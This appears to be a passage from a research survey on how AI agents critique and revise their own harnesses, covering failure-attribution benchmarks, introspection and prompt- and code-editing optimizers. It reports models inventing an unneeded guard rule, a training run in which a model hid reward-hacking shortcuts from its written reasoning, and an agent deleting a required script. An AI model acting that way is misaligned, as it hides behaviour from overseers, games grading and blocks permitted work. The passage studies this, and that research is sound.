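A critic can also find a fault where there is none. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the right response is to change nothing. A model reads records of a simple board game, with each move labelled legal or illegal, and then chooses which of four components to add to a harness. One component is a guard that blocks any "special-rule violation". Its real target is an illegal castling move. The game's move generator cannot produce one, but Wang and colleagues could insert one by hand when they wanted a real violation.

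In the main test, five models each made 12 choices under every condition. Wang and colleagues then varied the records and the prompt to find out what caused the errors.

| What the model received | Runs that added the guard |
|---|---|
| Records with real violations | 60 of 60 |
| Legal moves with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal moves, with a square repeated in some games | 15 of 60 |
| The same records, with a prompt that did not assume failures | 0 of 60 |
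| The same records, with a statement that the rules were complete | 0 of 60 |
| Legal moves with one of three patterns unlike any familiar game rule | 0 of 180 |

In the 15 mistaken runs, the models said that repeated moves to one square probably broke a special rule. The game had no such rule, and the records labelled every move as legal. The models seem to have borrowed the rule from other board games, many of which restrict repetition, to explain failures that the prompt had told them to expect.

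The effect depends heavily on the model. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 errors, and two of the five models produced none. Three more models, tested later, added the guard in 2 of 36 runs with repeated squares. The game is much simpler than a real harness, and the models chose from a short menu instead of writing code. The study shows that invented failures can happen and what triggers them, but it can't show how common they are in practice.

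An invented guard can also be hard to remove. Wang and colleagues ran a four-round loop in which the models could add components but not remove them, and the loop kept any addition that did not lower the score. The prompt no longer assumed failures and reported a perfect score in every round, but 11 of 60 harnesses contained the guard by the end. The chance of adding it was about 5% per round. At that rate, $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of harnesses would have it after 20 rounds. The guard blocks no legal move, so it does not lower the score and the loop keeps it.

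These results are a reason for caution about harness-level critique, but the remedies are simple. A neutral prompt or a single sentence about the rules prevented the error in one-off choices. In the loop, Wang and colleagues prevented it by accepting a guard only if the model cited a game with a real failure that the guard would stop. With that requirement, no harness acquired the false guard, and all 60 acquired the two guards they needed. The requirement depends on a reliable way to confirm that a failure happened, which many real tasks lack, unlike a board game.

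### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution is the task of finding the step or component that made a run fail, so it tests more directly whether the cause of a failure can be identified. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this task called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm that assembles a team for each question produced all but one of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One.

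Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run after someone corrects the action of agent $i$ at step $t$ and lets the later steps follow from it. The action is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the benchmark labels the earliest as the cause of the failure. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs and judging what would have happened without each error, since no corrected runs took place. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

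Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for a model to find the error. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o. Each cell gives the figure when GPT-4o also received the right answer to the original task, followed by the figure when it did not.

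| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 6.9 / 6.9 |

Reading the whole log helped the model name the right agent, while reading it in smaller pieces usually helped it find the right step. None of the methods found the step reliably. In the generated systems, where no log had more than 10 steps, no method beat a random choice of step when the model wasn't given the task's right answer. In the hand-built system, accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest logs, which had over 90 steps. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, found the step more often than GPT-4o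 did but was less consistent at naming the agent.

The logs in Who&When record what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues judged that, for at least 21% of the failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete inputs, tool records and descriptions of each system. A coding agent that could search these records named the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and the descriptions, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. This is some of the best evidence for the visibility explanation, because only the records changed.

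*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) improved the method of diagnosis with a system called EMFA. EMFA starts from the wrong final answer and traces back to the steps that supplied the information behind it. A model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. EMFA looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then narrows the suspects to at most four steps and picks the one whose correction seems most likely to have made the run succeed.

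In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a dedicated model on labelled failures. The model represents a run as two linked graphs, one of steps and one of agents. For each step, it combines what comes before and after with the record of the agent that took the step.

| Method | Failures tested | Right agent or component, % | Right step, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1 | 32.8 |
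| EMFA | Who&When, generated systems | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Coding agent with full traces | TraceElephant | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| The same, able to rerun the system | TraceElephant | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81.0 | 63.3 |

The rows are not directly comparable, since the benchmarks differ and the two TraceElephant methods were given the right answers to the tasks. On Who&When, the best rate for finding the right step in the hand-built system rose from 8.8% to 32.8% in about 17 months among methods that weren't given the answers. EMFA reached 32.8% with GPT-4o, the model Zhang and colleagues had used, so the gain came from the procedure. Newer open models lowered EMFA's accuracy, perhaps because its designers had fitted the prompts to GPT-4o. On TracerTraj, a prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 32.7% of runs, about half of ASCon's rate.

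All this work measures something slightly different from what a harness critic needs. A decisive error in Who&When is always an agent's action, so "the harness removed an instruction" isn't a possible answer. For the `load` run, its answer would probably be the edit at turn 31. TraceElephant comes closer, because it can also attribute a failure to a functional part of a single agent, such as its planning or tool-use module, or to a checking step that should have caught an earlier mistake and didn't. The final check that let the new argument through might therefore be responsible under TraceElephant's definition.

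A repair doesn't always need an exact diagnosis, which is the best objection to the causal explanation. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A developer could use totals across runs to decide which component to examine. A system can also test a suspected cause by changing the harness and running the task again, so that it observes what happens instead of judging what would have happened.

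Both replies require many runs. A single trace doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently or the harness had been repaired, and neither better logs nor a better model can fully make up for that. An agent with only one failed attempt will therefore keep having trouble identifying why it failed. This gets easier once the agent can compare many attempts or rerun parts of them.

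### Scoring: benchmarks reward the finished task

Researchers tend to develop what their benchmarks measure. If a benchmark uses a fixed harness and scores only task completion, a critic gets no credit for discovering that the harness loses instructions.

Both conditions are common. Zhang and colleagues note that SWE-Bench, which many agent studies use, measures only whether the agent resolved the issue. They contrast it with DevAI, a coding benchmark that also scores individual requirements. The finer scores show which requirement an agent missed, but people still have to work out which component was responsible.

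In many early experiments on self-critique, the harness had even fewer parts that could fail. In the grade-school maths tests, the pipeline was often little more than two or three prompts, so methods developed on them had almost nothing to criticise except the answer.

Task scores can also hide a harness fault completely, as they would in the `load` example, where the tests passed.

Researchers hold the harness fixed to compare models or critique methods on equal terms, but the result may apply only to that harness. Shah and Kathrotia report that the ranking of leading models often changes when researchers switch harnesses. Wang and colleagues cite similar evidence from five alignment-related benchmarks. On each benchmark, changing only the evaluation settings reversed the order of at least one pair of models.

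The claim that these scoring practices kept reflection at the task level is an inference, and the weakest of the five. The published record shows how researchers scored their methods, but not why they chose what to build. Other motives could produce the same pattern. For example, Reflexion and Self-Refine are easy to add to any agent, whereas a method that edits harness code has to fit a particular code base.

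Task scores can also encourage work on the harness. A better harness helps an agent finish more tasks, which raises its score on an ordinary benchmark if the rules allow the harness to change. OpenAI changed two harness settings and nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, with no change to how the games were scored.

Such a score can't show whether the diagnosis is correct. In Wang and colleagues' board game, a harness with the false guard and one without it both scored 100%. A benchmark for harness critics could include some harnesses with known, planted faults and others with none, and score whether the critic identifies the fault, repairs it, or correctly leaves the code alone. Changing the scoring in this way would require new tests more than new abilities.

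### Self-knowledge: what a model can tell about itself

The remaining explanation is that an agent must understand its own workings to criticise them, and language models understand theirs poorly. Recent evidence on how well they understand them is mixed.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, separate two kinds of introspection. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model produces $a$ after text $s$. Policy introspection is the ability to compute some fact about that behaviour,

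$$f(\pi(a \mid s), s),$$

directly, without first writing out the behaviour. The second word of the model's coming reply is one such fact. Mechanistic introspection also concerns the weights $\theta$ and the internal calculations that produce the behaviour.

The benchmark Introspect-Bench tests policy introspection on 796 items of four kinds. The model predicts one of the first ten words of its reply, predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning, identifies which of five similar questions produced one of its answers, or writes clues that a fresh copy of itself must use to guess a secret word. It must answer the prediction questions without writing any reasoning.

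The ten models predicted the requested word 38% to 60% of the time and identified the right question 36% to 61% of the time, where chance would give 20%. Each model guessed more than 90% of the secret words, so that task hardly distinguishes between them. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did ($p = 0.021$).

Naphade and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own behaviour. But the model may not need a separate description of itself to predict its third word, because it can use the same learned associations that will produce the word. Naphade and colleagues also trained a small model to begin its replies with arbitrary labels. It became better at predicting those labels when asked, without any training in prediction, so ordinary training on a behaviour can apparently produce some knowledge of it.

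They did not test mechanistic introspection, which they describe as very limited even in large models. A model's explanation of why it made a mistake therefore deserves less trust than its prediction of what it will do.

Written reasoning records some of the steps that led to an action but can omit others, and training can make the record less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a high score) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

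Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, shows that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

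The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. In this run, a critic that relied on the written reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. Shah and Kathrotia's rule also depends on the reasoning to show whether the model had found the right fix. If the reasoning omits part of what influenced the model, the rule may assign the failure to the wrong side.

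However, the self-knowledge explanation mostly fails to explain why agents overlook harness faults, because the harness is ordinary software outside the model's weights. Its turn limit is a number in a settings file, its compaction rule is code, and its memory is text on a disk. An agent can read all of these, and so can a person or a different model. VIGIL worked from another agent's event log and source code, with no access to that agent's internals. Chen and colleagues' recording program needed no cooperation from the agents it observed.

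Even accurate introspection wouldn't have caught the `load` fault, because nothing inside the model indicated that the ban was missing. An accurate report of the model's reasoning would have given faster loading as the reason for adding the argument. Comparing the saved request with the summary would have shown that the summary left out the ban.

Poor self-knowledge is a lasting obstacle to explaining why a model misread a complete summary or ignored a rule that was still in its context. Reading the harness shows only what the model received. Repeated runs with altered inputs can show which changes affect the model's behaviour, and they are better evidence of this than its own explanation.

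## Agents that revise their own harness

A developer can remove most of the obstacles to reflecting on a harness by giving a model the traces of many runs, permission to edit the harness, and a way to rerun tasks after each edit. The systems in this section leave much of the diagnosis to a language model, unlike VIGIL, which used handwritten rules, and they test the model's edits on real tasks. Their designers generally don't let the model edit the grading program or the logs, so that it can't raise a score by changing how the score is computed.

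### Rewriting prompts from traces

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) works with programs that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. In a program that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, for example, one module summarises the results of the first search and another writes the second query, with ordinary code passing text between them. GEPA rewrites the prompts by repeating five steps, and leaves the code and the model's weights unchanged.

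1. Choose one version of the program from a pool, and one of its modules in rotation.
2. Run that version on three training tasks, and collect the traces, the scores and written feedback.
3. Give a model the module's current prompt, the traces and the feedback, and have it write a better prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it if the score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on a larger validation set.

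GEPA chooses which version to revise from those that have the best score on at least one validation task, and favours those that lead on more tasks. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the best average on the validation set. With Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, this way of choosing versions to revise raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the search always revised the version with the best average.

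On HotpotQA, the feedback in step 2 lists the relevant documents that the program hasn't yet found, which requires the answer key. The prompt for the second search query was originally a one-line request for a query. GEPA's version includes the instruction that the query should find what the first search missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the whole program's score on HotpotQA rose from 38.0% to 69.0%.

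Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, raised Qwen3 8B's average to 48.9 using 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO did better on one benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. All scores come from test tasks that were not used to choose the prompts.

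GEPA revises only prompts, which is the most limited kind of harness edit, so it can work around a fault in the code that passes text between modules but cannot fix it.

### Editing the harness code

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. Its optimizer, which proposes the edits, is Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The optimizer has access to a folder containing the source code, scores and full traces of every harness tried so far. In each round, it chooses which files to read and writes one or more new harnesses as Python programs. The outer loop then runs them and adds the results to the folder. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

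The folder is too large for one context window. Testing a single harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, compared with at most 26,000 per test in the earlier optimizers that Lee and colleagues surveyed. The agent therefore searches the files with ordinary command-line tools. On terminal tasks it read a median of 82 files per round, split about equally between earlier code and traces. Lee and colleagues think this way of working became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. Earlier systems may also have stopped at the task because their models could not have made much use of such a folder.

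To find out which records matter, the researchers limited what the optimizer could read while it designed harnesses for text classification, such as predicting a criminal charge from a case description. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| What the optimizer could read | Median harness | Best harness | Harnesses that beat a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 | 26 |
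| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 23 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 39 |

The median harness found with raw traces beat the best harness from either of the other conditions. Summaries added almost nothing, probably because a summary's writer has to guess which details will matter later. These scores come from the tasks used in the search, so they overstate how well the best harness would do elsewhere. On separate test tasks, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, still well above the 40.9% scored by ACE, the playbook method.

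One of the harnesses from this search used self-critique. It had the model draft a label, looked up five past examples that supported the draft and five that contradicted it, and then prompted the model to keep or change its answer. It averaged 40.1% on the test tasks. The harness that scored 48.6% had no review step. It listed every possible label at the start and showed the model pairs of similar cases with different labels. On this task, giving the model better information before its first answer helped more than having it review that answer.

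### A correct diagnosis that did not help

The search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows how a model reasons about a harness. It started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong human-built harness that makes the agent confirm it has finished. In the traces, the optimizer found agents that had solved a task early and then spent 30 to 60 more steps rechecking it. It traced the extra steps to the harness's code. When the agent reported that it was done, the harness set a flag and returned a checklist. Any command the agent ran to work through the checklist cleared the flag, so the agent's next report brought back the same checklist.

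This is a fault in a state transition, and Cruz wrote that most agents don't reflect on such faults. But removing the two lines that cleared the flag lowered the score. Perhaps the extra checking helped on other tasks, or the drop was partly due to chance.

The optimizer also had to diagnose its own mistakes. Its first two versions each combined a code fix with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and the score fell from 64.4% to 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, it identified the prompt as the common factor and suggested that agents were deleting files the task needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the code fixes, and scored 63.3%. The result fits that explanation, although the code fixes still did not raise the score above the original 64.4%.

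After six versions that scored below the starting harness, the optimizer tried an addition that left the existing behaviour alone. Before the model's first turn, the new version runs one shell command and gives the model a list of the files, programming languages and package managers on the machine. This saves the agent a few turns of looking around, and the version was the best of the run. With Opus 4.6, the final harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6%, compared with 33.7% for Terminus-KIRA.

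Lee and colleagues searched for the harness and tested it on the same 89 tasks, so these scores can't show how it would do on new ones, though they did check its code for text copied from particular tasks. The gain with Opus 4.6 is also small, at fewer than two tasks. Their mathematics experiment is better evidence of transfer. A harness that selects worked examples raised accuracy on 200 new olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which the search had not used.

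### Self-Harness step by step

In Meta-Harness, a strong coding agent often works on the harness of a weaker model. In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model could improve its own harness. The starting harness had only a short system prompt, tools for files and shell commands, and a settings file with places for instructions, subagents and limits on tool use. The model may edit only the settings file. Each round of revision has five steps.

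**Run the tasks.** The agent attempts two sets of tasks, called held-in and held-out. The model later sees evidence from the held-in runs only.

**Describe each failure.** An evaluation system gives every failed held-in run $r_i$ a signature

$$\phi(r_i) = (c_i, q_i, m_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the reason the grader rejected the run, $q_i$ is the part the agent's behaviour played in causing that, and $m_i$ is the general pattern of behaviour. Suppose two runs on the `load` task fail the same test of the public interface. In one, the agent forgot a ban that a summary had dropped, and in the other it ignored a ban that was still in its context. The runs share $c$ but differ in $m$, and they need different repairs.

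Failed runs belong in the same group only if all three parts of their signatures match. The evaluation system lists large groups first if a harness edit could plausibly fix them. The system records only failures, so the original `load` run, which passed its tests, would never appear.

The same model, running in its current harness, proposes several different small edits. It works from the groups of failures, the parts of the file it may change, examples of behaviour worth preserving, and notes on earlier attempts. Each proposal must address one failure pattern, change only what that pattern requires, and state the expected effect and the risks. The model may skip a group if the tasks seem too hard for it or the failures look random.

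**Test, accept and merge.** The system runs every proposal on both sets of tasks, normally twice. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ are the changes in the number of passes on the held-in and held-out sets, it accepts a proposal when

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \quad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0.$$

It then merges the accepted edits into the harness for the next round.

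Suppose an agent attempts 40 held-in and 20 held-out tasks twice each. In ten failed runs, the required output file is missing because the agent kept exploring without writing anything. The model proposes two fixes.

| Harness (invented figures) | Held-in passes, of 80 | Held-out passes, of 40 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 36 | 17 | – |
| Edit A: write a first version of the output file early | 41 (+5) | 17 (0) | Accept |
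| Edit B: stop the agent after ten commands that change no file | 44 (+8) | 16 (−1) | Reject |

Edit B gains seven passes in total and Edit A gains five, but the rule rejects Edit B because it loses one pass on the held-out set. Rejecting it is sensible if some tasks require long exploration, but it may be a mistake, since a loss of one pass in 40 could easily be chance.

Luck can also get a useless edit accepted. If an edit had no effect and every attempt in the example had the same independent 45% chance of passing, the edit would still meet the acceptance rule about 28% of the time. When several proposals compete in each round, a few useless edits will probably get through.

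Merging adds a further risk, because edits that work separately can conflict, and the algorithm adopts the combined harness without first applying the rule to it. The next round measures the combined harness, but only as the new starting point.

### Results on Terminal-Bench

Zhang and colleagues used 64 of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and left out those that needed images or unreliable websites. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed before and after the harness was revised.

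| Model | Held-in | Held-out | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 42.2 → 53.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.0 → 36.7 |
| GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 46.1 → 57.0 |

The edits differed from model to model. MiniMax's final harness has an instruction to create the output file early, and it interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating itself. Qwen tended to retry failed commands. In one run, it struggled to edit a script that the task required, deleted the script, and stopped. Whenever a tool reports an error, Qwen's new harness adds a reminder to create the missing file. GLM-5's harness includes instructions for installing programs so that they remain available in later shell commands.

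The model never saw traces from the held-out tasks, but scores on those tasks helped decide which edits were kept, so they were not an untouched test. Because the rule rejects any single edit that lowers the held-out count, the final score is unlikely to be below the starting one even if the edits do nothing. The percentages are consistent with 21 held-out tasks attempted twice each, which would make MiniMax's 21-point gain nine more successes in 42 attempts. On the larger held-in set, MiniMax gained only seven points. An edit designed from held-in failures would not normally help three times as much on other tasks, so chance probably inflated the held-out figure.

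The overall gains are still too large to dismiss, especially for Qwen, whose pass rate doubled. The low starting point helped, since Zhang and colleagues' first harness had no limit on repeated tool calls and no check before stopping. Lee and colleagues started with a harness that experts had already refined and saw much smaller gains.

Self-Harness also raised the scores of all three models on SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld. The smallest gain was 3.5 points, for GLM-5 on SWE-bench, and the largest was 40.6 points, for the same model on AppWorld, where its score rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. GLM-5's new AppWorld harness included instructions to read every page of a list before acting and to distinguish requests for an action from requests for information. Previously, the model had read only the first page of a user's payments and missed some of the records it needed to change. Qwen gained 29.7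 points from two similar prompt instructions. A written rule can evidently work very well when it supplies a fact about the environment that the model was overlooking.

### Stricter rules for accepting an edit

Other systems built in 2026 have tried to make acceptance depend less on luck. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that three accepted harnesses scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they won their rounds, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. Because scores are noisy, the harness that wins a round is usually a little lucky as well as good. If its lucky score becomes the standard for the next round, a harmless edit looks like a step backwards. The remedy is to measure each newly accepted harness again before judging the next edit, as Self-Harness does at the start of every round.

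Net counts can hide damage as well. An edit that fixes ten tasks and breaks nine counts as an improvement of one. The rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts the two separately. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the old harness solves task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the same for the new one. The gain and the loss are

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-x_i)\,y_i, \qquad L = \frac{\sum_i x_i(1-y_i)}{\sum_i x_i}.$$

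The rule accepts an edit only if a cautious low estimate of $G$ reaches one threshold and a cautious high estimate of $L$ stays within another. This takes many tasks, because an edit that breaks none of eight tasks the old harness solved could still have a true loss rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. If it breaks none of 48 such tasks, the limit falls to 6%. The experiments also set aside 56 tasks in each of four settings to audit the decisions afterwards.

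A separate audit is necessary because any set of tasks becomes a less reliable test when a search uses it repeatedly. *VideoEvolve* (2026) treats its validation set as part of the search and keeps a different one for the final evaluation. *VACE* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its acceptance step.

Strict acceptance criteria can rule out every proposed edit. In one pilot, *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) required an edit to preserve accuracy on two validation sets, use at most 90% of the original harness's tokens, and improve on its predecessor in some respect. None of the eight proposed edits passed. Six failed a check for overlapping text, and the other two added tokens without improving the answers.

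In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare the output of each harness version only with the previous version's. This takes relatively little compute, with one new run and one comparison per round. It suits open-ended work that has no automatic grader, but luck and the judge's biases can easily sway a single comparison.

### A written rule and a check in code

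The test of written rules described earlier was part of a larger experiment. Shah and Kathrotia compared several ways of improving one harness on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. In every condition, their optimizer, Gemini 4 Carbon, read the same development traces of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one condition it wrote rules for the agent, and in another it rewrote all four parts of the harness at once, with no test before adoption. In the gated condition it edited one part at a time, and each edit had to cause no loss on eight validation tasks, show evidence that the new code had run, and stay within a limit of 110,000 tokens per task.

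The 40 test tasks came from two projects, one of them new to the optimizer. Shah and Kathrotia then moved each finished harness, unchanged, to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

| Harness | Solved with Flash | Tokens per task with Flash | Solved with Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 114,800 | 10.0% |
| Written rules | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 60,500 | 15.0% |
| Full rewrite | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 451,600 | 30.0% |
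| Gated edits | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 46,700 | 37.5% |

The full rewrite raised the turn limit to 28 and kept recent file contents and command output at full length, so the context grew with every turn. The gated harness solved almost as many tasks with about a tenth of the tokens. Three of its four proposed edits passed the gate. One shortened tool output more than two turns old and added a short status line. Another showed files in sections and blocked the agent from finishing without making changes. The third kept the agent from stopping until the edited files compiled and a test had succeeded. The gate rejected the other edit, which raised the turn limit from 12 to 18. That edit had helped on the development tasks but lowered the validation score and exceeded the token limit.

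The written rules also banned stopping early but, as described earlier, did not reduce unverified stops. A rule is just more text in the context, so it makes early stopping less likely only if the model gives it enough weight when it decides whether to stop, and by then the context may be full of old file contents. The code check runs after that decision. When the model requests to finish, the harness inspects the files and the test record and sends the agent back to work if anything is missing. In O'Connor's notation, the rule changes the text $p(s_t)$, but the model can still ignore it, while the check changes $h$, so the same request to finish leads to a different next state.

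The check lets an agent stop without verifying its work on its last turn, so that unfinished work isn't lost, and one of Argon's 20 runs on the unfamiliar project ended that way. The check doesn't explain most of the improvement, since Argon never stopped without verifying in the starting harness and still solved only two of those 20 tasks. Much of the gain probably came from shortening old output, but Shah and Kathrotia did not run the harness with each edit removed, so the check's contribution is unknown.

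Forty tasks are enough to establish the large difference in success rates but not the small ones. A 95% confidence interval for 2 successes in 40 runs from about 1% to 17%, and for 16 in 40 from about 26% to 55%. The gated edits therefore clearly beat the starting harness. The full rewrite's lead over the gated edits is a single task, as is the difference between the starting harness and the written rules. These intervals also leave out chance in the search, since each method produced only one harness and a second search might have produced a better or worse one. With only eight validation tasks, a single result could have reversed a decision to accept or reject an edit. The difference in tokens is much larger and has an obvious cause in the code, so it is easier to trust.

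### Which model does the reflecting

Only some of these systems have an agent that reflects on its own harness.

| System | Model that proposes the edits | Model that does the tasks | What it may edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Apparently the same model | GPT-4.1 Mini or Qwen3 8B | Prompts |
| Meta-Harness | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Several, including Opus 4.6 | All the harness code |
| Self-Harness | The same model in the same harness | MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5 or GLM-5 | One settings file |
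| Gated edits on SWE-bench Lite | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Four code modules, one at a time |

Self-Harness comes closest to the reflection that Cruz found missing, but its evaluation system supplies each failure's cause and pattern. The model works from these digests, not raw logs, to choose a target and write the edit. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that summaries were nearly useless. The digests may succeed because they combine many failures of the current harness, whereas Lee and colleagues' summaries replaced the traces of earlier candidates. A smaller model might also struggle to find what it needs in a folder of raw traces. No experiment has compared the two kinds of evidence with the same model and tasks.

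People can also diagnose the errors themselves. In *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of a supercomputing centre, a human reviewer identifies a recurring error and proposes one limited change. Before testing it, the reviewer names the cases that should improve and others that should stay the same. This makes an unexpected result harder to explain away, and an automatic system could also make such predictions before each test.

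It is unclear how strong the proposing model has to be. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which mid-sized models wrote updates to prompts and skills that were as useful as those of the best models, since diagnosing a batch of traces is easier than solving the tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests models on improving another agent's harness, finds that newer releases generally do better. The results may differ because each test leaves a different amount of work to the model. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the model has to design the whole search and decide which experiments to run, while a system like Self-Harness fixes those steps in advance and the model only writes the edit.

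## Harness revision compared with retries at equal cost

A search over harnesses, such as Self-Harness, attempts the same tasks many times, so a higher final score doesn't by itself show that the harness has improved. The score might rise just as much if a developer spent the same number of attempts on plain retries with the original harness and kept the best result for each task. The search can also fit the harness to the tasks it has seen, for instance by copying one task's solution into the prompt. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that evolve programs, where simple methods performed about as well as elaborate ones once the comparison was fair.

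*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) compared harness revision with plain retries, giving each the same number of attempts per task.

### Four ways to spend five attempts

| Method | What changes between attempts | What remains for later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | Nothing, since the attempts are independent | Nothing |
| Sequential refinement | The model receives a summary of its last attempt | Nothing |
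| Harness evolution | A model revises one harness after a round of attempts at all the tasks | A harness for any task |
| Per-task harness revision | A model revises a separate harness for each task after every attempt at it | A harness fitted to one task |

Wang and colleagues call the last method "harness scaling". They used AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering) for harness evolution, with its search for ready-made harnesses turned off. In AHE, a model reads the traces of each round and edits the prompt, tools, memory and other parts of the harness.

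The tasks were the 89 command-line problems of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired edition of the benchmark used for Self-Harness. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini all started with a minimal harness whose only tool was a shell. In one condition, the methods could not use the tasks' tests, so the model chose among its own parallel attempts, and the sequential methods submitted their last attempt. In the other, the test results guided each revision and selected the final answer. The figures are percentages averaged over the three models and two runs.

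| Method | Without tests | With tests | With tests, solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task harness revision | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. GPT-5.4 fell the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%. Each model had to judge from its own traces what had gone wrong, and such judgements are often unreliable. Parallel sampling helped all three models. It requires less judgement, because the model only has to pick one of five finished attempts.

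The middle column exaggerates the advantage of retries when tests are available. For parallel sampling, it counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed, which is why the same figure appears in the last column. For harness evolution, it gives the success rate of a single attempt with the revised harness. The last column uses the same measure for every method, and there harness evolution trails parallel sampling by 3 points instead of 12, while per-task revision is ahead of it. Still, the revised harness raised the success rate of a single attempt by only 2.1 points, on the same tasks that the search had used.

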